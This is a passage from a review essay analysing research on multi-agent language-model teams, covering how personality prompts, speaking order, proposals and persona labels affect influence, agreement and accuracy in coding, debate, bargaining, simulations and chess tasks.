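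*Agents with Feelings?* tests more stringently whether coding is protected from the effects of personality prompts, because it measures success by whether programs pass hidden tests. Teams of a planner, an implementer and a reviewer attempted 282 programming problems on each of four open models. All three agents in a team shared one of 54 profiles, which combined high, low or neutral levels of conscientiousness, openness and extraversion with an emotion such as fear or happiness. Pass rates for the best and worst profiles differed by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, or 20 to 32 problems, depending on the model.

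Comparing the best of 54 profiles with the worst exaggerates the effect, since luck alone would separate them somewhat. Across all the profiles, anger still lowered the odds of solving a problem by 21% relative to happiness, and fear lowered them by 16%. High conscientiousness lowered them by 8% relative to low conscientiousness. These effects are modest, and two of the three come from emotions rather than personality. The study also left out agreeableness, so it doesn't directly contradict Keluskar and colleagues. But it does show that a team's instructions can affect its results even in coding, which has formal rules.

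It also found that personality prompts changed what the agents did more than their tone. Results differed between the best and worst profiles, while the share of the reviewer's messages with a negative tone differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. In 13.0% of cases, fearful reviewers asked for changes to code that was already correct, compared with 4.3% for happy reviewers. Fearful teams therefore used more computation without getting better results.

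### Is it disagreeableness or nastiness?

To separate the two, Keluskar and colleagues repeated the experiments with their milder prompt, the "neutral wording" in the table above. This prompt describes an agent that is candid and sceptical of consensus, and that also prefers efficiency to diplomacy.

The disagreements almost disappeared. GPT-4o and Grok-3 agents had none in coding, even though they were prompted to be sceptical, and only DeepSeek's φ rose substantially. The four models' φ values had been within 0.02 of one another with the harsh adjectives, but spread over a range of 0.45 with the neutral wording. The similarity between models under the standard prompt was therefore largely a shared response to the harsh adjectives.

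The results for outcomes are more mixed. GPT-4o's research milestones recovered from 3.5 to 8.9, against a baseline of 10.5, so the wording caused most of the drop. Grok-3's recovered only from 11.8 to 12.4, against a baseline of 17.0, and DeepSeek's from 5.8 to 6.1, against 9.7. All three informative models also still made fewer deals than at baseline. Keluskar and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier claim that the task's structure alone explained the damage.

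Grok-3's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that personality prompts mainly change how agents talk. In coding, its φ barely moved, from 0.440 at baseline to 0.442 with the neutral wording. Yet its coding milestones fell from about 14 to 11.9, and its research milestones fell by more than a quarter. The coding loss may be noise, but the research loss is nearly as large as the one under the harsh prompt. The neutral instruction seems to have affected the work without making the coding agents more argumentative.

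One possible cause is the preference for efficiency. An agent prompted to be efficient might stop sooner or revise less, and revision helps agents reach milestones. That would be an effect of the prompt, but not really of disagreeableness. A control with only the efficiency clause would help to separate the two.

Later researchers have heeded the warning about loaded adjectives. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described each personality in neutral language, with one strength and one drawback. A judge model that didn't know which description each agent had been given rated the agreeable agents' writing at 7.00 out of 7 for agreeableness, compared with 5.33 for a balanced control, so mild wording can evidently convey a trait. However, they described only the high end of each dimension, so a well-tested neutral prompt for low agreeableness is still missing.

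### Whether there is room for more agreeableness

High agreeableness had much less effect on conversation than low agreeableness. It moved φ by no more than 0.12 in any model, and by only 0.01 or 0.02 in GPT-4o and Grok-3. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to developers training their models to be helpful and cooperative. A prompt for high agreeableness therefore adds little, while one for low agreeableness conflicts with the training and produces a large change. On this account, personality prompts are mainly a way to make agents adversarial.

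Two independent studies support the premise. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and the trained versions described themselves as about half a standard deviation more agreeable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined open models by steering their internal activity instead of prompting them. The models' default traits followed the norms that training had rewarded. Steering mainly amplified departures from those defaults and barely changed behaviour that was already typical of an assistant.

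But the bargaining results don't fit the conclusion. High agreeableness raised the agreement rate from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o, from 18% to 26% for DeepSeek, and from either 31% or 40% to 60% for Claude. If training had already made these agents as accommodating as they could be, they would have made those deals anyway. A model can also become less stubborn in debate. Xu and colleagues found that making the stronger agent more agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 5.13 points.

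I think the most natural reading is that training has nearly saturated polite conversation but not willingness to concede.

A GPT-4o agent without a personality prompt already sounds friendly, but it will still reject a price. Claude's coding milestones also rose, from 12.1 to 17.5, when it was prompted to be highly agreeable. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few tasks for this to be much evidence of a ceiling.

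### Personas that delay agreement without improving it

The best evidence from teams for this view comes from qualitative coding, in which researchers label each utterance in a conversation according to a list of categories. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had agents label utterances from online mathematics tutoring, using eight categories such as greeting, instruction and encouragement.

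Borchers and colleagues had two agents label each utterance and then discuss any differences. If they still disagreed, a third, neutral agent decided. Each of the two had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona, which gives six possible pairings. The researchers ran every pairing at three temperatures on six open models, and compared over 77,000 decisions with labels from human experts.

Pairs with different personas were slower to agree than pairs with matching ones in four of the six models. In the smallest model, Llama 3B, different personas roughly halved the odds of agreeing immediately. Higher temperature delayed agreement in all six. But matching personas made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the labels in any model.

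Group discussion rarely improved on a single agent. Borchers and colleagues compared the two 432 times and found 70 significant differences. The single agent did better in 65 of these, and the group's five wins all involved one model and one category, "guiding feedback". Even there, only about 80 of 900 sampled turns from discussions that had corrected a label included a reason.

However, the accuracy measure could miss an improvement in spotting rare categories. Human coders applied all but one category to fewer than 10% of utterances. At those rates, an agent that answered "no" to every category would agree with the humans about 92% of the time, which is higher than any model's overall score. The result is therefore good evidence that personas can change the process without an obvious gain, but weaker evidence that they don't affect the quality of the labels.

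### One disagreeable member

Few people would deliberately build a team made up entirely of disagreeable agents. A more realistic design has one sceptic among cooperative colleagues, in the hope of stopping them from agreeing too soon. Keluskar and colleagues tried this in a pilot with three of their models, putting a single disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position of an otherwise ordinary team. These are the milestone counts:

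| Model and task | No disagreeable agent | First | Second | Third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.05 | 10.90 | 10.70 | 9.30 | 9.50 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.47 | 9.70 | 4.20 | 7.60 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.15 | 12.30 | 7.10 | 7.60 | 10.90 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.00 | 13.60 | 12.90 | 13.10 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.06 | 9.20 | 5.33 | 10.10 | 8.80 |
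| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.75 | 6.10 | 7.67 | 4.00 | 5.82 |

Keluskar and colleagues write that a disagreeable agent in first position can match or slightly exceed the baseline of an ordinary team, and they recommend using one there as a critic. Their figures don't support this, since no placement beat that baseline in any row. First position was the least harmful of the three for GPT-4o and Grok-3, but not for DeepSeek. A recommendation to try first position if a team must include a disagreeable agent would fit these results better.

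The disagreeable agent's position nevertheless made a large difference. In GPT-4o's research teams, moving that agent from first to second place cut the milestones from 9.70 to 4.20. In five of the twelve cases where the agent came second or third, the team did worse than a team of only disagreeable agents. This may be because the first agent has no teammate's proposal to reject, while a later one can obstruct work already under way.

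In the coding tasks, though, position also determines the job. The first agent creates the code, the second revises it and the third optimises it. A hostile reviser may do more damage than a hostile author because of its job rather than its place in the order. The pilot can't separate these explanations, and it gives no margins of error. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to give every agent the same job and change only who goes first.

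## The view that speaking order and process decide who leads

The third view is that an agent's influence comes mainly from its situation rather than its character. An agent may lead because it spoke first, because it made the most proposals, or because of what happened earlier in the conversation. If this view is right, two identical agents can become leader and follower, and swapping their places in the conversation would reverse the roles.

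Xu and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order by giving every agent the same job and changing only who spoke when. In the pilot by Keluskar and colleagues, the agents did not all have the same job.

### The same agents in a different order

Each team had two weak agents running on the same model and one strong agent running on a different model that scored higher alone. Ten pairings, drawn from seven models, debated 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The questions came from four tests: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). No agent had a personality prompt. The strong agent spoke either before or after the weak agents, and the group's answer was the majority answer in the last round. Because the weak agents had two of the three votes, the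 strong agent normally had to persuade at least one of them for its answer to win.

As a formula, with S and W for the answers that the strong and weak models give when working alone and F for the group's final answer, the measure of influence described earlier is

strong agent's influence = (questions where S ≠ W and F = S) / (questions where S ≠ W and F is S or W)

Suppose a team debates 200 questions. On 100, the two sides gave the same answer when working alone, so neither can prevail. On another 10, the group ends with an answer that neither side started with. If the group ends with the strong agent's answer on 54 of the remaining 90, the strong agent's influence is 54/90, or 60%, and the weak side's is 40%. The measure uses answers given alone because an answer given during the debate may already reflect what the agent has read.

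These are the averages across the ten pairings:

| Test | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Group accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
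| All four | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 combinations of pairing and test, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, though in one the difference was tiny. Groups were more accurate with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 combinations, and the average gain was only 2.3 points.

Ability still matters. Even in last place and outnumbered two to one, the strong agent prevailed in most disputes. Xu and colleagues also estimated how the order effect changes with the gap in ability between the two models. If G is the number of percentage points by which a pairing's gap exceeds the average gap, then

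advantage of speaking first = 21.0 − 0.39 × G

A strong agent whose lead is ten points larger than average therefore gains about 17 points of influence from speaking first, instead of 21. Accuracy did not follow this pattern.

The pairings had limited variety because the strong agent always ran on one of two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 72.9% of the influence when it spoke first and 48.2% when it spoke last. The more capable Gemini 3 Flash had 86.8% when it spoke first and 69.5% when it spoke last. A strong model from another developer might lose more or less influence by speaking last.

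It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from speaking first. A strong agent that speaks last reads two answers before giving its own, and those two will often match because they come from the same model. When they match, the strong agent is outnumbered as well as speaking later. Debates between one weak and one strong agent would help separate the effect of speaking order from that of being outnumbered, as would putting the strong agent in the middle.

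### The best position depends on the procedure

Going first helps in sequential debate, but in simultaneous debate the answer read last can have the advantage. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran simultaneous debates between copies of the same model, keeping the first-round answers the same and changing the order in which agents read them. Putting the correct answers last improved accuracy by 22.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on two reasoning tests, and by 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

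Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which ones are correct, so it measures the effect of position but isn't a usable method. Zhang and colleagues also tried a practical version that puts the most widely shared answer last. Its gains were smaller, for example 8.8% for Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction.

The two findings are compatible. A model reading a list may give more weight to the last item, but in a sequential debate the first answer affects what later speakers write, so several messages may repeat it by the end of the round.

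The advantage of going first can also fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat debated political topics in all six possible orders. Speaking order significantly affected the agents' average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. This may be because the partisans had a side to argue in every round, whereas an agent answering a science question can drop its answer.

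### A stubborn agent in last place

If an agent loses influence by giving way too easily, then telling it not to should win some of that influence back. Xu and colleagues tested this in debates where the strong agent spoke last, giving a personality prompt either to that agent or to both weak ones. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the same debates with no personality prompts:

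| Who had the prompt | Trait | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Low agreeableness | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent | High agreeableness | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents | Low agreeableness | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents | High agreeableness | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent | Low extraversion | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Strong agent | High extraversion | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Weak agents | Low extraversion | +3.9 | +0.8 |
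| Weak agents | High extraversion | +3.9 | +0.1 |

These results rule out the strict version of the third view, that speaking order decides who leads regardless of personality prompts. Changing the strong agent from high to low agreeableness raised its influence by 20.6 points, almost exactly as much as moving it from speaking last to speaking first. Low agreeableness recovered a little under half of the influence the strong agent lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy.

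However, most of this effect may come from the instructions in the prompt, such as the one to resist updating, rather than from the trait. With GPT-4o-mini as the weak model and Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one, the full prompt made the influence of a disagreeable strong agent differ from that of an agreeable one by 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. With a shorter prompt that names the trait but gives no instructions, the gap for the same pair was only 4 points across all four tests. The group also did no better with a disagreeable strong agent than with no personality prompt (74.2% against 74.4%). This check covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a designer who wants a strong agent to stand firm should tell it directly to do so.

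Extraversion mainly affected the length of agents' justifications, which were generally longer with a high-extraversion prompt than with a low one. Agreeableness had no consistent effect on length, so the less agreeable agents didn't prevail by writing more.

Xu and colleagues describe extraversion's effect on influence as unsystematic, but in the table, whichever side had an extraversion prompt lost three to four points of influence, whether the prompt was for high or low extraversion. Both prompts include instructions for how the agent should behave when it revises its answer, which may encourage it to revise. If any prompt of this kind lowers influence by that much, then the weak agents' agreeableness had no effect of its own, and low agreeableness helped the strong agent more than the table indicates. A control prompt that sets all five traits to neutral would show whether the prompt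 alone lowers influence.

### Why more influence for the strong agent does not always help

Giving the strong agent more influence did not always make the group more accurate, even though the strong agent is more often right. Making the weak agents highly agreeable added 3.8 points to the strong agent's influence but nothing to the group's accuracy. Xu and colleagues then combined a disagreeable strong agent with agreeable weak ones. Compared with changing only the strong agent, this raised its influence from 68.4% to 71.4% but lowered the group's accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%.

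Influence measures whose answer the group adopted, not whether that answer was right. In the invented example above, suppose that the strong agent was right on 50 of the 90 disputed questions, the weak side was right on 20, and neither was right on the other 20. A group that always followed the strong agent would get 50 right. A group that followed the strong agent on 45 of the 50 questions where it was right, and the weak side on 15 of its 20, would get 60 right. If that second group also followed the weak side on the 20 questions where neither was right, the strong agent's influence would be only 50/90, or about 56%. The group does best by following whichever side is right, and raising the strong agent's influence does not necessarily improve that choice.

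Xu and colleagues think the weak agents do contribute something, because a group with the strong agent speaking last scored 66.4%, compared with 62.3% for the strong agent alone. But the strong agent had four turns in the debate, while on its own it answered once, with a very brief explanation. Some of the gain may come from the extra turns. A fairer comparison would have the strong agent revise its own answer over four turns.

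They conclude that the strong agent needs enough resistance to be heard, but not so much influence that it drowns out the others. That fits the results for the combined prompts but not for speaking order, since groups where the strong agent spoke first had both the highest influence (79.8%) and the highest accuracy (68.8%). How the strong agent gains its influence may matter more. If it speaks first, the weak agents read its reasoning and can still object. The high-agreeableness prompt tells them to accommodate others and move towards compromise, so they may give up correct objections. However, accuracy differs by less than one point between the two sets of prompts, and Xu and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

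### Leading by making proposals

In a longer interaction, an agent's activity may matter more than its place in the order. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a farming village without a chief. It had 18 agents, of which 12 belonged to two families of six and the other six had no relatives. In each of 30 rounds the villagers went through these steps:

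1. They formed communities, mostly with agents to whom they felt close.
2. They made speeches and proposed how to divide labour among three resources. Each agent planned its own work and could suggest plans for up to three others.
3. Each agent made its own final decision about how to work. Nobody had to follow a proposal.
4. The community pooled what it had produced and shared it out according to members' preferences, and the agents updated their opinions of one another.

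The main outcome is "decision authority", which is high when other agents' final decisions closely match what an agent proposed to them and low when they don't. Ji and colleagues used a regression to see what predicts it. When all the villagers started with the same skills, the result was

authority = 0.82 × proposals + 0.05 × complexity of speech + 0.10 × accumulated gains + 0.08 × closeness to others − 0.14 × family membership + other terms

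These quantities are in standard deviations, except family membership, which is yes or no. An agent one standard deviation above average in proposals was 0.82 standard deviations higher in authority, other things being equal. None of the other four listed effects was statistically significant. Adding proposals to the regression raised the share of variation in authority it explained from 11% to 70%. When each group specialised in a different resource, the coefficient for proposals was 0.78 and the share explained rose from 10% to 69%.

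In the village where agents had equal skills, closeness to others predicted authority more strongly for family members than for outsiders, but this difference largely disappeared once the regression accounted for proposals. Agents that adapted their work to the community's needs gained no authority from doing so in that village, and only a little in the specialised one.

The result is not enough to show that agents lead by proposing, because part of it comes from how authority is defined. An agent that makes no proposals to others automatically has an authority of zero, so proposals and authority are bound to rise together to some extent. A fairer test would include only agents that had made at least one proposal.

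The measure also can't distinguish persuading an agent from predicting what it would have done anyway. Because the villagers soon settled into stable specialities, an agent that tells a specialist to carry on with its usual work will score well even if the specialist ignores the message. To tell the difference, the researchers could ask agents for their plans before they see any proposals, or randomly withhold some proposals. Agents may also propose more because others already listen to them, rather than gain influence by proposing more. Ji and colleagues warn that the rise in explained variation doesn't identify a cause.

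They ran the main simulations on DeepSeek-V3 and report that GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model gave similar patterns. But in one comparison, the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical on several measures, some to three decimal places. Two separate sets of simulations are unlikely to match that closely, so the GPT-4o-mini replication is hard to rely on.

The village study also can't show that activity matters more than personality, because it compared activity with wealth, family and social standing, and none of the agents were assigned Big Five traits. Giving some agents an extraversion prompt would show whether personality affects how many proposals an agent makes and whether those proposals are more influential.

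### Identical agents that grow apart

If experience can turn identical agents into leaders and followers, differences should appear in a group whose members all start with the same instructions. Researchers at the University of Tokyo have looked for such differences twice.

The first study, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on a small version of Llama 2, had no assigned personality or memories, and differed only in name and location. At each of 100 steps, every agent messaged those within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation to serve as its memory, and chose where to move.

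The agents did become different. Those that had met others tended to stay put more. They wrote about hills, caves and treasure that didn't exist, and these inventions spread among neighbours. One agent introduced the hashtag "#cooperation", a neighbour picked it up, and a third agent adopted it after joining them.

The researchers also gave the agents the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types using four either/or scales. At the start, nine agents were INFJs and one was an INTJ. At the end, there were four ISTJs, three ENTJs and one each of three other types. The test describes ENTJs as outspoken planners and ISTJs as modest and loyal. Takata and colleagues interpret the result as a split into "broadly leader-like and follower-like personalities".

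This is weak evidence of leadership. At the start, the agents scored close to the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a few changed answers could give an agent a new type. ENTJ was also the most common type in further runs where the agents could not exchange messages, so agents can become supposed leaders without interacting. Communication did increase the number of different types, but the researchers didn't check whether the ENTJs directed the group or the ISTJs followed anybody.

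The second study is more about behaviour. It uses the El Farol bar problem, a classic economics puzzle about a bar that is pleasant unless too many people go. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 identical GPT-4o agents around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. Only agents in the bar could tell whether it was crowded, and the instructions gave no reason to go there.

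Most agents went anyway, and over ten runs of 1,000 steps the number inside the bar settled slightly above the limit. The agents reacted sensibly to crowding. Those inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, while those outside chose to stay out 39.0% of the time when it was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded.

Agents behaved differently from one another here too. Some stayed outside until the end of a run. Another, Agent 18, consistently tried to relieve the crowding, for example by leaving the bar and announcing that it was making room for others. Takata and colleagues describe this as an altruistic role that emerged by itself. They didn't report how many such agents appeared across the ten runs, or how often an agent would seem consistently altruistic by chance. Agent 18 didn't direct anyone, so its behavior shows role differentiation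 but not leadership.

The link with an agent's own history has better support. When the bar first became crowded, the agents that remained for the next 50 steps had already been inside significantly longer than those that left. Takata and colleagues interpret this as inertia, meaning that time spent inside makes an agent less willing to leave. But the same pattern would appear if agents that already had memories of enjoying the bar stayed longer both before and after it became crowded. Swapping two agents' memories mid-run would test whether history is the cause.

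The social behaviour came from the model's training as well as from interaction. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents stopped gathering in groups beforehand and mostly went in one by one. The rules and the space were the same, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about bars and libraries.

### When only the label changes

A model's training can also affect whom agents believe. In *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025), each agent's persona was a gender or a race, such as "woman" or "Asian". The researchers used language models to write the opening answers and arguments in advance, then changed only the persona label attached to them. In the problem-solving task, all the agents spoke at once, so none had the advantage of going first.

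There were two tasks. In one, a pair of agents started with different answers to a science question. In the other, one agent tried to change another's mind about a claim, for example on police body cameras. Li and colleagues measured two things by pairing an agent that had a persona with one that had none:

- **Trustworthiness** is how often the agent without a persona switches to the position of the agent with one.
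- **Insistence** is how often the agent with a persona refuses to switch to the other's position.

On average, trustworthiness differed by 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted personas, and insistence by 4.7 points between the most and least insistent. The table gives trustworthiness for four of the personas:

| Task | Model | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
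| Problem solving | GPT-4o | 85.5% | 86.8% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Problem solving | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.6% | 52.9% | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | 71.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| Persuasion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 47.5% |
| Persuasion | DeepSeek-V3 | 76.7% | 80.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% |

Agents believed a White persona less often than a Black one in all six rows, and a male persona less often than a female one in five. Li and colleagues also conclude that male and White personas are less insistent, but the evidence for this is mixed. In problem solving, agents were slightly less insistent as men than as women. In persuasion, GPT-4o and Gemini agents were slightly more insistent as men, and Gemini's most insistent racial persona was the White one.

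Agents also tended to give way more readily to others with the same persona. When one Gemini agent tried to persuade another whose persona had the same race, the listener changed its mind 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. When several Gemini agents tried to persuade one listener, Black personas persuaded a White listener more often than White personas persuaded a Black one, and the gap grew from 10 to 27 percentage points as the number of persuaders increased.

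This complicates the third view in a different way from the results on agreeableness. In the trustworthiness test, the agent with the persona contributes only a prewritten argument, so it can't behave more stubbornly or politely. Neither speaking order nor the speaker's personality can explain the difference, which comes entirely from how the listener reacts to the label.

It can also affect whether the group gets the right answer. Among GPT-4o groups that reached a consensus, accuracy was 10% higher when Black agents started with the correct answer and White agents with the wrong one than when the researchers swapped the labels. So designers who give agents varied backgrounds to make them think differently may also change which agents the others believe.

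## Whether traits change decisions in chess

A personality prompt may change what an agent chooses, or only how it explains the choice. These effects are hard to tell apart in research proposals and bargaining, because someone has to judge which result is better. In chess, a program can check the move without considering what the agent wrote about it. If an agent given an aggressive prompt promises a fierce attack but plays the same quiet pawn move it played without the prompt, only its language has changed.

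In *Persona Vectors in Games*, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to shift traits such as altruism and forgiveness, then had it play standard games from game theory. Both its choices and its justifications changed, but they sometimes did not match.

### Legal moves and good moves

A chess test can check whether a model's move is legal or whether it is good, and most legal moves in most positions are bad. Naming a legal move after reading a list of earlier moves mainly tests whether a model can keep track of the pieces. Both kinds of test are common. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, found that 20 of 28 studies of language models dealt with how models represent the board, and 19 with how they choose a move.

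To judge whether a move is good, researchers use a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and scores the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, converted an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to

chance of winning = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A player with an advantage of 200 centipawns has a 67.6% chance of winning, and a player with a deficit of 200 has a 32.4% chance. A move that takes a player from the first position to the second lowers that chance by about 35 percentage points, and a drop of 30 or more counts as a blunder. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its turns and found the engine's best move on 4.1%. The reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, blundered on 4.2% and found the best move on 19.5%. Checking only whether moves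 are legal would miss most of that difference.

### Three agents and one chess piece

The first study to combine assigned traits, teams and chess tested only whether moves were legal. In *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, Jintian Zhang and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-3.5 one of two traits. The easy-going prompt described the agent as "objective and unbiased" and open to persuasion if another agent's answer made sense. The overconfident prompt included the words "confident in your answer and often persuades other agents to believe in you". Both prompts also described the agent as a chess expert.

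Teams had three agents, which allows four mixtures: all overconfident, two overconfident and one easy-going, one overconfident and two easy-going, or all easy-going. The agents first answered alone and then went through three rounds. In each round, either all three debated or all three reflected, so there were eight possible orders. Every team tried every order on three sets of 50 items, five times each:

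- **School subjects.** Multiple-choice questions in high-school science, mathematics, statistics and computing.
- **Mathematics.** Competition problems of medium to high difficulty.
- **Chess.** The agents read the moves of a game so far and the location of one piece, then named a square to which that piece could legally move.

If the piece is a knight still on g1 and the pawns around it have not moved, both f3 and h3 are correct, and the agents need to name only one. A legal queen move that loses the game scores the same as one that wins it. The chess results therefore show whether traits affect how well a team tracks the position and follows the rules, but not whether they affect its strategy.

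### Similar accuracy, different readiness to agree

These are the percentages of correct team answers, averaged over the eight orders:

| Team | School subjects | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three overconfident | 56.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Two overconfident, one easy-going | 55.6 | 44.7 | 49.2 |
| One overconfident, two easy-going | 56.1 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Three easy-going | 55.9 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

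Accuracy across the combinations of team and order ranged from 42.0% to 54.8% in chess, from 34.4% to 70.4% in school subjects and from 33.6% to 53.2% in mathematics. Jintian Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mixture of traits made no clear difference to accuracy.

The paper's own significance tests gave mixed results. For a fixed order, the four teams differed significantly in 17 of 24 comparisons, including all eight in chess. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, from July 2023, only one of 24 comparisons was significant. With four open models, 11 of 95 were significant, when chance alone would produce about five.

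The 17 significant results are weaker evidence than they appear. The newer GPT-3.5 ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical from run to run, and several teams got exactly the same score in all five trials. With so little variation, even a tiny gap between two teams easily passes the significance test. Passing shows only that the gap would recur on the same 50 items, not that it would appear on others. Each item is worth two points, so the overconfident teams' three-point lead in chess amounts to one or two positions.

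The small sample also weakens the conclusion that traits don't matter. If a team gets about half of 50 items right, its score has a standard error of around seven percentage points from the choice of items alone. Comparing teams on the same items reduces this problem, but the comparison could still miss a real difference of a few points. All four teams also had trait prompts, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the mix of traits but not the effect of having traits at all.

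Traits had a clearer effect on agreement. The researchers counted the different answers each team was still giving after each round, in teams of two to ten agents. Teams made up entirely of easy-going agents were generally the most likely to agree, which is unsurprising because their prompt encouraged them to accept a persuasive answer.

The overconfident prompt was less effective. Jintian Zhang and colleagues report that agents with this prompt lost their overconfidence in groups, judging by their wording and how often they kept their answers. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages extreme overconfidence and to models' tendency to agree with whoever they talk to.

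The prompt did work in a check with a single agent. The agent answered a chemistry question wrongly, and a person told it the right answer without giving reasons. With the overconfident prompt it kept its wrong answer, while with the easy-going prompt it apologised and switched. In a team, agents also read one another's reasoning, which may be harder to dismiss than a correction without reasons. The overconfident prompt also tells the agent to persuade others, but doesn't tell it to keep its answer when they object.

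### Why the order of debate and reflection can matter in chess

The next table shows the same results averaged over the four teams instead. D is a round of debate, R is a round of reflection, and the last column covers the earlier version of GPT-3.5.

| Order | School subjects | Mathematics | Chess | Chess, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, D, D | 68.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| D, D, R | 65.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
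| D, R, D | 55.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 45.7 |
| D, R, R | 59.1 | 37.6 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| R, D, D | 41.3 | 39.8 | 49.6 | 42.9 |
| R, D, R | 48.2 | 42.2 | 49.0 | 31.8 |
| R, R, D | 55.7 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 41.0 |
| R, R, R | 54.0 | 38.0 | 52.4 | 16.9 |

In school subjects, changing the order of debate and reflection changed accuracy by as much as 27 points, far more than changing the traits did. Orders that began with debate generally did best. In chess, the newer GPT-3.5 scored about the same whatever the order, though three rounds of reflection gave its best result. With the earlier version, three rounds of reflection gave the worst chess result by a wide margin.

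The scoring may partly explain this. Jintian Zhang and colleagues took the majority answer as the team's answer and counted a failure to agree as an error. That is reasonable when a question has only one right answer, but a chess piece can often legally move to several squares. If three agents each name a different legal square, the team is marked wrong even though every agent is correct.

Reflection makes this more likely because a reflecting agent doesn't see the other agents' answers, while debate lets the agents settle on one square. A team's score can therefore rise from one round to the next without any agent getting better at chess. The open model Qwen 72B fits this account, scoring about 42% after three rounds of debate and 8% after three of reflection. Agents on the newer GPT-3.5 may have avoided this problem by naming the same square from the start. Scoring each agent's square separately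 would show how much of the gap comes from illegal moves and how much from disagreement.

Two further results may have the same cause. Teams with an odd number of agents generally beat teams with an even number, which the researchers attribute to avoiding ties. Accuracy also tended to fall when some agents debated while others reflected in the same round. In chess, the difference was significant in four of the seven orders the researchers could test. A reflecting agent in such a team can't coordinate its answer with the others.

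Still, these results mostly favour the view that process matters more than personality. Nothing the researchers did with the two traits affected accuracy as much as putting debate first did in school subjects.

### What counted as conformity

The study is also a common source for the claim that agents conform as people do. Jintian Zhang and colleagues found that conformity was widespread and increased over the rounds. It was beneficial with GPT-3.5 and Qwen 72B, but harmful with Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 2.

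Those findings depend on an unusual definition of conformity. An agent conforms if it gives the answer that most agents gave in the previous debate round, so an agent that was already in the majority and repeats its answer counts as conforming. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, people who conformed went against what they could see for themselves.

The test of whether conformity helps has a related problem. The researchers sort the conforming agents into four groups by whether each was right before and after the round. They call conformity beneficial if more of these agents end up right than wrong:

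(wrong → right) + (right → right) > (right → wrong) + (wrong → wrong)

By definition, a conforming agent ends up with the earlier majority's answer, so it is right exactly when that majority was right. The inequality therefore holds whenever the majority was right more than half the time, even if no agent ever changed its mind. It mostly reflects how accurate the model is. Both Llama 2 models got fewer than a quarter of the chess items right under any order, so their majorities were usually wrong and conformity was bound to look harmful.

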